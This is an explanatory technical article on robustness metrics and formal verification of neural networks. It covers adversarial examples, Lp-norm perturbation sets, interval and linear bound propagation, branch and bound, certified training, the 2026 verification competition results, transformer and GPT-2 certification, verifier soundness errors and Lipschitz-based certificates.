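# Computable metrics and certificates for the robustness and trustworthiness of machine learning models

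## What a robustness or trust metric measures

A robustness metric is a number that describes how well a machine learning model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change. Trust metrics are a broader category that also includes how often a language model produces harmful text and whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Engineers compute these metrics because accuracy on a test set, the usual measure of quality, leaves out a lot. Test examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how the model handles inputs that someone has altered on purpose. A test set of ten thousand examples will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

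Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, to label pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The average pixel change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) finds this weakness in most convolutional networks, the type built for images.

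Counting a model's errors under random noise does not reveal how vulnerable it is to deliberately chosen changes. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misread only 1.54% of the test images. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.065 reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%, so testing with noise alone would have made the network look very robust.

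### Property, inputs and quantifier

Every robustness or trust metric depends on three choices: the property that should hold, the range of inputs over which it should hold, and whether it should hold always, on average or with some probability (the quantifier). Two metrics with the same name can differ in any of these choices.

For an image classifier, the property is usually that the predicted class stays the same. For a language model, it may be that no output is harmful according to a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model. For stated confidence, it is calibration, meaning how closely the confidence matches how often the model is right. Small changes in the property can reverse the result. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft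 at five inputs. They tested whether moving the input by at most 0.018 could shift any output score by a given tolerance. At one input, the network failed for tolerances of 0.01 and 0.02 but passed for 0.03.

The range of inputs can be those near a single example, a distribution of inputs, or every input the model could receive. A worst-case requirement fails if there is even one counterexample in that range, while a probabilistic requirement tolerates some. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces the probabilistic version to researchers who thought the worst case was too strict for real networks to satisfy. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things. The probability that random noise causes an error is useful for assessing the effect of a dirty camera lens, but is little help in assessing the risk from an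 attacker.

Many published metrics combine the worst case around each input with a frequency or average over inputs. In Wang and colleagues' survey, adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within a given distance, and adversarial severity is the average distance from those inputs to their nearest adversarial example. Reporting both distinguishes a model with a few inputs that fail under very small changes from one with many inputs that fail only near the distance limit.

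### Measuring the size of a change

A worst-case claim must limit the changes it covers, because enough repainting can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7. The altered inputs the claim covers form the perturbation set. Researchers usually define this set with an Lp norm, which measures the size of a change. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, and L2 is straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any one coordinate, and L0 counts the coordinates that changed. With two coordinates, the points within a fixed distance of the original input form a diamond under L1, a circle under L2 and a square under L-infinity.

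The norms give very different numbers for the same change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.1 gives a change of size 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm. None of these norms matches human perception very closely. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) call the choice of distance a difficult question and use Lp norms, as most of the field does, for consistency with earlier work.

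Given a norm, an input's minimum adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness at a point as this distance. To score a whole classifier, it divides each distance by the norm of the image and averages the results over the data.

### Local and global robustness

Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input x₀, for a distance δ, if it gives every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ the same label as x₀. This means that the minimum adversarial distance at x₀ is greater than δ. One drawback they point out is that the result may not carry over to other inputs. Another is that δ has to be chosen separately for each input, because an input near a genuine border between classes should have a small one.

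Global robustness requires a classifier to be robust at every input. No useful classifier can meet this requirement if it is taken literally. Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) argue in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier on real-valued inputs that ever gives two different answers must switch between them somewhere, and two points on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. Their smallest example has a single input feature and switches class at about 0.6946, so the training point 0.7 is robust only to changes below 0.0054. They also used Marabou, a verification program, to search real networks for pairs of nearby points with different classes. They found a pair 0.001 apart in an MNIST network in under two seconds, but the search on a convolutional MNIST network timed out after an hour.

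A network can satisfy weaker versions of this requirement. Katz and colleagues require only that the scores of nearby inputs differ by less than a tolerance ε, which permits a change of label where two classes are nearly tied. Another version lets the classifier abstain near a border. Checking the score-based version takes much more computation than checking one neighbourhood, because the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network over a far larger region. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' tool could check local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes and global robustness for networks of a few dozen.

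Izza and Marques-Silva go further and argue that checking local robustness at sampled points can never establish that a classifier is robust. This is correct for robustness over the whole input space. Most published results, however, give only the share of test inputs that are robust, and the objection does not invalidate them. That share is also a fair estimate for future inputs from the same distribution. It is no longer a fair estimate under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the test data, so the criticism does apply in that case.

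### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier anyone can compute the minimum adversarial distance by hand. Take the score

f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2,

with one class where the score is positive and the other where it is negative. At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 − 4 + 2 = 4. The border between the classes is the line where f equals zero, and the nearest change of class lies on the perpendicular to that line. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the formula: divide the absolute score by the L2 norm of the weights. Here the weights are 3 and −4, their L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the distance is 4/5 = 0.8. The change itself is (−0.48, +0.64). It leads to the point (1.52, 1.64), where the score is exactly zero, and any step beyond that flips the class.

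Under L-infinity, each coordinate may change by up to d. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by d reduces the score the most, by 3d + 4d = 7d, so the score reaches zero at d = 4/7, or about 0.57. In general, this distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If the permitted change is 0.6, the same point is therefore robust under L2 but not under L-infinity.

The example also shows a slip in how Wang and colleagues define the upper bound on the robust radius. Their definition requires every change at least that large to flip the class. But moving any distance from (2, 1) in the direction (3, −4) only raises the score, so the class stays the same. An adversarial example at distance 0.8 proves only that some change of that size flips the class.

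The L-infinity distance to the decision boundary tends to shrink as the number of input coordinates grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that in a linear model whose n weights have average magnitude m, moving each input coordinate by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow et al. trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This is provably the worst change of that size for a linear model, so the remaining 1% is the exact robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

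### Why deep networks have no such formula

Deep networks commonly contain many ReLUs, units that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For a fixed set of active units (those receiving positive numbers), the network is a linear function and the formula above applies. But the active set changes as the input moves, so the border that the formula finds may lie in a region where a different linear function holds. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active units to check, which is about 10⁹⁰ for one collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs.

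Cleverer algorithms skip most of the combinations, but no known method avoids the difficulty in general. Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at a point is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Even approximating the distance can be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, for the L1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons.

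The DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues uses a sequence of linear approximations. It replaces the network by its tangent at the current point, steps to the class border of that approximation, and repeats until the network's predicted class changes. The result is a real adversarial example, though not necessarily the nearest one. Such estimates can differ widely between methods. In their comparison on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, DeepFool found changes averaging 0.19% of the size of the image, while an older single-step method gave 4.7%, about 25 times as much.

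### Bounds from below and from above

Since the exact value is usually infeasible to compute, researchers bound it from above and below. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of robustness proofs, states the problem in terms of a margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. An input is robust if the smallest margin over the perturbation set is positive for every rival class.

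An attack tries particular points in the set and records the lowest margin it finds. This value is an upper bound on M, the true minimum margin over the set. If it is negative, the attack has found an adversarial example, so the input is not robust. A proof method such as bound propagation replaces the network with a simpler function that never exceeds the true margin, then finds the minimum of that function. This minimum is a lower bound on M, and if it is positive, this proves the input is robust. Sometimes the attack finds no adversarial example and the proof also fails, which leaves the input undecided.

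Counting over a test set gives

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness succeeded. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. If the model classifies an input correctly but both the proof and the attack fail, the input counts as a failure in certified accuracy and as a success in accuracy under attack. The model's true robust accuracy therefore lies between the two. Similar bounds hold for a single input. The minimum adversarial distance is at least the certified radius, within which a proof excludes any change of class, and at most the distance to any adversarial example an attack has found.

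The interval between certified accuracy and its upper bound can be narrow or wide. BICCOS, the verifier in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), proved 56.0% of the test images robust for one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The upper bound was 57.5%. For another CIFAR-10 network the figures were 54.5% and 65.0%, which left about a tenth of the images unresolved. An older verifier, β-CROWN, had proved only 47.5% for that same network, so the gain came from a better verifier. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports more than three times the certified accuracy of both earlier tools on two CIFAR-10 networks under L2 changes. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weak model or a weak verifier, and the number alone is not enough to distinguish them.

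Some looseness in proven bounds is unavoidable. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes that every lower bound of the common type based on convex relaxation must become loose once the permitted L2 change is large enough. Weng and colleagues compared their fast bounds with exact distances on small networks and found that the bounds were a half to a third of the exact distances, but more than 10,000 times faster to compute.

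Attacks err because they follow the slope of the score and stop at a local minimum. Carlini and colleagues measured the error on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They started from the adversarial example that a strong attack had found and used an exact verifier to narrow down the true minimum distance by binary search. In the 38 of 90 L-infinity runs that finished, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038, though many individual cases were off by 30 or 40%. That is a good result for the attack, but the network was tiny and the other runs timed out. *E-Globe* (2026) tested projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps along the slope while staying inside the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10 images, the attack found adversarial examples in about 0.002 seconds each, but the margins it reached were often more than 0.2 above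 the true minimum. This gap matters little when the margin is already negative, since any adversarial example settles the question, but when the attack finds none, one may still exist.

Besides proofs and attacks, people also evaluate models using random samples, fixed benchmarks or records of failures in use. Most of these methods could give results that are either too high or too low.

| Kind of evidence | Output | Main assumptions | Direction of error |
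|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Certified radius, certified accuracy | The verifier is sound; the perturbation set contains the changes that matter | Understates robustness |
| Statistical certificate from random noise (smoothing) | Certified radius at a stated confidence | Independent noise samples; users run the noise-averaged model | Understates robustness, apart from a small stated chance of a false certificate |
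| Attack | Accuracy under attack, attack success rate | The attack is strong; any judge labels outputs correctly | Overstates robustness |
| Sampling | Estimated failure probability with an interval | Independent draws from the distribution of interest | Either way; small samples often miss rare failures |
| Benchmark score | Share of fixed test items passed | The items resemble real use and were absent from training | Either way; too favourable if the items leaked |
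| Observation in use | Count or rate of known failures | People notice failures and report them | Usually understates failures |

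## Proof by checking a finished network

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to determine whether every input in the set satisfies the condition. It either proves that they all do, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time and leaves the question open. Verifiers can check local robustness and many other properties in this way. For example, a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return should never give a smaller estimate for a broader query.

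A sound verifier never reports a false property as proven. A complete one always reaches an answer if it has enough time. The fast methods are incomplete, so they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

### Worst-case cost

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT helps show why. The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that encode these puzzles as networks with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause above can become the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units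 per variable can compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time.

This result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Researchers have posed 186 verification problems about the collision-avoidance networks mentioned earlier. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem, and the fastest tools solved most in a few seconds.

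### Interval bound propagation

The main algorithms are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1.

Suppose a verifier has to prove that y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2, so the property holds, but the verifier hasn't yet proved it.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for the result of every operation. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₁ − x₂. After the ReLUs, both quantities lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5. For y to reach 4, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would have to equal 2 at the same input, which would require x₁ = 2, a value outside its allowed range. IBP does not rule this case out because it bounds the two quantities separately, although both depend on x₁ and x₂.

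IBP takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. In deep networks, however, the error usually grows from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods in this family can give very loose bounds but work well in practice.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a linear relaxation method, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

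ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval bounds cannot capture. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer's units with lines until the bound is a linear function of the inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute, as with the linear classifier earlier. CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which it can compute by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

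For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz. In the example, a slope of 0 for both units proves y ≥ 0, while a slope of 1 only proves y ≥ −2. α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. Poor tuning can loosen the bound, but the bound is still sound because every slope in the range is valid. Tuning doesn't improve the upper bound of 3, because the upper line is already as low as a straight line can be while staying above the ReLU at both ends of its input range. At the point (1, 0), for example, each ReLU outputs 1, but the upper line allows 1.5.

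Several tools use zonotopes instead. A zonotope represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1, with a new variable for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. On the example, it gives a range from −1 to 3, which has the same upper bound as CROWN's range but a looser lower bound. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains that limiting the number of these variables makes the computation faster but less precise.

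### Branch and bound

Neither method has proven y ≤ 2.5. Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, according to whether a particular ReLU is active or inactive. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so it needs no relaxation. The verifier computes a new bound for each case and splits a case again only if its bound is still too high.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No division | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Divide on x₁ + x₂ |
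| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Proven |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3 | Divide on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proven |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proven |

The proven cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2, and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. The verifier needed three final cases instead of all four combinations of signs. Discarding large groups of combinations early makes the method feasible for a network with hundreds of ReLUs.

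The amount of work also depends on how close the property is to being false. Linear relaxation alone proves y ≤ 3.5. The property y ≤ 1.9 is false, and an attack could refute it quickly by trying the point (1, 0). Problems are usually hard when the property is true by a small margin or false with few counterexamples.

A verifier can also divide the range of an input. Dividing the example at x₂ = 0 and repeating the relaxation on each half lowers the bound from 3 to 8/3, which is still not low enough. Dividing inputs works best when the network has few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, divides inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

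The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). The β refers to multipliers that include a case's conditions in its bound. If a case requires z ≥ 0, an upper bound stays valid after adding βz for any β ≥ 0, and a good choice of β can tighten it. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities linking several units at once, and can derive some of them from cases it has already proven.

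SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, shows how much of this performance comes from branching, which means dividing the problem into cases. It runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 collision-avoidance properties that other tools proved in 2026.

### Certified training

Some networks are much easier to verify than others. The network y = 2ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum of 2 on the square as the example above, and interval arithmetic gives that maximum exactly. But it computes a different function, since it outputs 0 at (0, 1) and the original outputs 1. Certified training moves a network towards weights for which the bounds are tight, which usually lowers its accuracy somewhat.

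For each training image, the algorithm propagates intervals for the whole perturbation set. It takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, computes the training loss from these pessimistic scores, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. IBP needs little enough computation to run at every training step. A newer method, MTL-IBP, mixes this loss with the loss on adversarial examples found by an attack, in order to restrict the network less.

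In principle, a network with tight interval bounds can still compute a complex function. Neural networks are known to be able to approximate almost any function, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* reports a theorem that the approximating network can be one that interval bounds can verify. But the construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain, so the theorem offers little help in building a real classifier.

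Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. The test used α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Data and L-infinity limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Range for robust accuracy |
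|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

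When a complete verifier finishes on an image, it has either proven robustness or found a counterexample, so only the images on which it timed out remain uncertain. The upper end of each range counts all of those images as robust.

At 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 has a certified accuracy almost six points higher than the wide one, but their ranges overlap, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two. It is certainly harder to verify. At 8/255, the uncertainty is just over one point, so the low certified accuracy is due to the network, not the verifier. Training the same architecture for the larger limit also lowered its standard accuracy from 83.54% to 57.19%.

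Narrowing the ranges further would take a lot of computing time. Checks on the six networks timed out 2,994 times, at 1,000 seconds each, which is about 35 days of computing without an answer.

### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances, divided into 24 groups of related instances called benchmarks.

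A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a missing answer scores zero. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the tool finishes in time. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

The right answer is usually unknown in advance, so a tool that reports a violation must supply the counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. They accept a reported proof unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample to the same property.

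| Tool | Score | Reported proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines techniques that other verifiers already used, with a possibly new method for dividing problems on a GPU.

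The 94% figure depends on how the benchmark designers chose the instances, so it is not a general success rate for verification. For a benchmark on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove. For one based on the six certified networks above, they deliberately included instances on which α,β-CROWN had timed out before. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of those 60 instances, and Vibecheck solved 33.

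### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes were. Verifiers can therefore prove some properties of a network this size, but these results don't show that they can certify VGG-16 against changes as large as researchers commonly allow for smaller networks.

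A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of its instances. No tool proved any property of three traffic-sign classifiers, which have fewer than two million parameters each and round most of their weights to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and the other nine remained unresolved.

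Two better indicators of how hard a property is to prove are the number of inputs that can vary and the number of units that can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation set. The program ReluSplitter generates harder test problems by increasing the second number. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more ReLUs that can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

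Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of IBP and CROWN must fit all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. They adapted two techniques from large-model training to spread this data over several GPUs. This eases the memory limit but doesn't tighten the bounds.

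### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. A ReLU depends on one number, so two lines enclose it well. Attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and apply softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. Each of these operations needs its own relaxation, and the errors accumulate.

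The competition's two vision transformers were therefore very small, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation, which rescales the data according to each input, with a simpler kind. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task was to prove robustness to L-infinity changes of 1/255 on 200 instances. The designers had excluded instances that were easy to prove and those where an attack succeeded. α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

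The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed the images with known adversarial examples, so it is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

Better relaxations are still improving verification. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds with adjustable parameters, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. The method verified many instances that earlier methods could not, and its advantage in comparisons of the computed ranges grew with the depth of the network.

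The most ambitious result on a language model is for GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters and twelve layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for proving that the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numerical vectors representing the prompt change slightly. Computing a precise bound for each of GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens is infeasible, so the method computes precise bounds for a small group of leading candidates and a cruder bound for the rest.

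The test used 50 prompts for each size of change. In one setting, the proof method and a search by sampling agreed on 25 of the 50. For the other 25, the leading token passed the comparison with its main alternatives, but the cruder bound for the remaining vocabulary was too loose to complete the proof. The model tested is considerably larger than the competition's transformers. But the property covers only one token at a time and small numerical changes, so users can't infer from it what happens if someone rewords the prompt.

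Other work addresses parts of the model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the effect of a single attention head along one chosen direction. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. The paper also notes that interval bounds for attention are first-order, so halving the size of the input region only about halves the error. Researchers haven't established any such rate for the linear and zonotope methods. NeuralSAT's developers published ZonoGPT, a zonotope-based approach to GPT models, in September 2026.

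*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that to prove that a model has a property on all possible prompts, a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one, and that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A proof is practical only if the permitted prompts have a structure the verifier can use, such as a set of patterns or logical rules.

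One workaround is to verify a small classifier that screens text for a larger system. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies it. One of the two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. The designers generated variations of each sentence that preserve its meaning, then took the smallest box containing all their vectors. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

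α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662. Neither outcome translates directly into a statement about sentences. A counterexample may be a vector that no real sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover a paraphrase whose vector lies outside the box.

### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it. Marabou, a well-established verifier, took third place in the 2024 neural network verification competition, but the α,β-CROWN team then discovered that Marabou's results on vision transformers were unsound. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) explains that Marabou passed part of each problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample was possible in cases where the researchers expected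 one to exist.

In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools received penalties in the regular track. Agate had the most, with 955, followed by NeuralSAT with 94 and nnenum with 58. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they do not measure the number of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes many of its penalties to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its penalties on safeNLP. It solved 963 instances there, but the penalties reduced its total to −3,270 points and its score for the benchmark to zero.

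A tool can also avoid penalties without being sound. SobolBox samples many inputs and searches around those with the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report the property as proven, although its developer describes these results as unsound. It still received the full 100 points on two benchmarks because its reports matched those of the other tools. The column of reported proofs above therefore depends on each tool's methods as well as the competition's checks.

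Rounding causes a subtler problem because verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with limited precision. Earlier competitions let a counterexample's input exceed its limits by a small tolerance, which could change the answer. In the example network, y ≤ 2.0001 is true for inputs between −1 and 1. If the tolerance allows x₁ = 1.0001, y reaches 2.0002 and the property appears false.

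The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it receives full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof. They run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes the decisions reproducible. Other software could still give a different answer when a case is extremely close to the limit.

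Benchmarks with known answers test soundness more directly. The networks built from 3-SAT puzzles include 50 with a counterexample and 50 without. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark. SoundnessBench, designed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's attack found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 and received its only regular-track penalty on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT received eight. The organisers plan to explore scoring against known answers, because their current rule depends on another tool finding the counterexample.

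A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the example network, the proof would list the three final cases and the inequality that bounds y in each. The checker would use exact arithmetic to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each inequality is correct. It would not rely on how the verifier chose the cases or tuned its slopes, so bugs there could not lead it to accept a false proof. Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published methods for producing such proofs. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for the competition to require them.

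## Bounds from the Lipschitz constant, proved and estimated

The verifiers described so far analyse one region of inputs at a time, so each new input needs a new analysis. Another kind of proof uses a single number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant. This is the largest factor by which the network can multiply the distance between two inputs. With an upper bound on this constant, an engineer can certify a prediction with little more than a run of the network and a division, but it is hard to find a bound small enough to be useful.

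### The certificate

If a network is K-Lipschitz in L2, two inputs a distance d apart have vectors of class scores at most Kd apart. Let m be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores at some input. For the predicted class to change, another class's score must at least equal the score of the class that was originally highest.

Say the leader's score falls by a and the rival's rises by b. The gap closes only if a + b is at least m. But the scores can move by at most Kd in total, so a² + b² ≤ K²d². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, which gives √2·Kd. The class therefore cannot change while √2·Kd is less than m, and the certified radius is

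r = m/(√2·K).

The remaining classes' scores are at least as far below the top score, so the same radius holds for them. With m = 1.2 and K = 1, the radius is 0.85.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give a sharper bound in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They take the gap between the predicted class's score and each rival's score, divide it by the Lipschitz constant of that gap, and keep the smallest result. For the linear classifier in the first section, this bound equals the exact distance, 0.8. For a deep network, it is usually smaller than the true distance, because the network may be steepest somewhere else or in a direction that doesn't close the gap.

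### Why multiplying layers gives loose bounds

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix M stretches distances by at most the operator norm of M, the greatest factor by which M lengthens any vector. A ReLU never increases a distance. Multiplying the operator norms of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on K. If each of ten layers has operator norm 2, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With the same gap of 1.2, the certified radius drops from 0.85 to 0.0008.

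The product of the layers' operator norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be a direction that the next layer shrinks. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each has an operator norm of 2, but their effects cancel. Five such pairs, with ReLUs between the layers, form a ten-layer network with a product bound of 1,024 and a true Lipschitz constant of 1.

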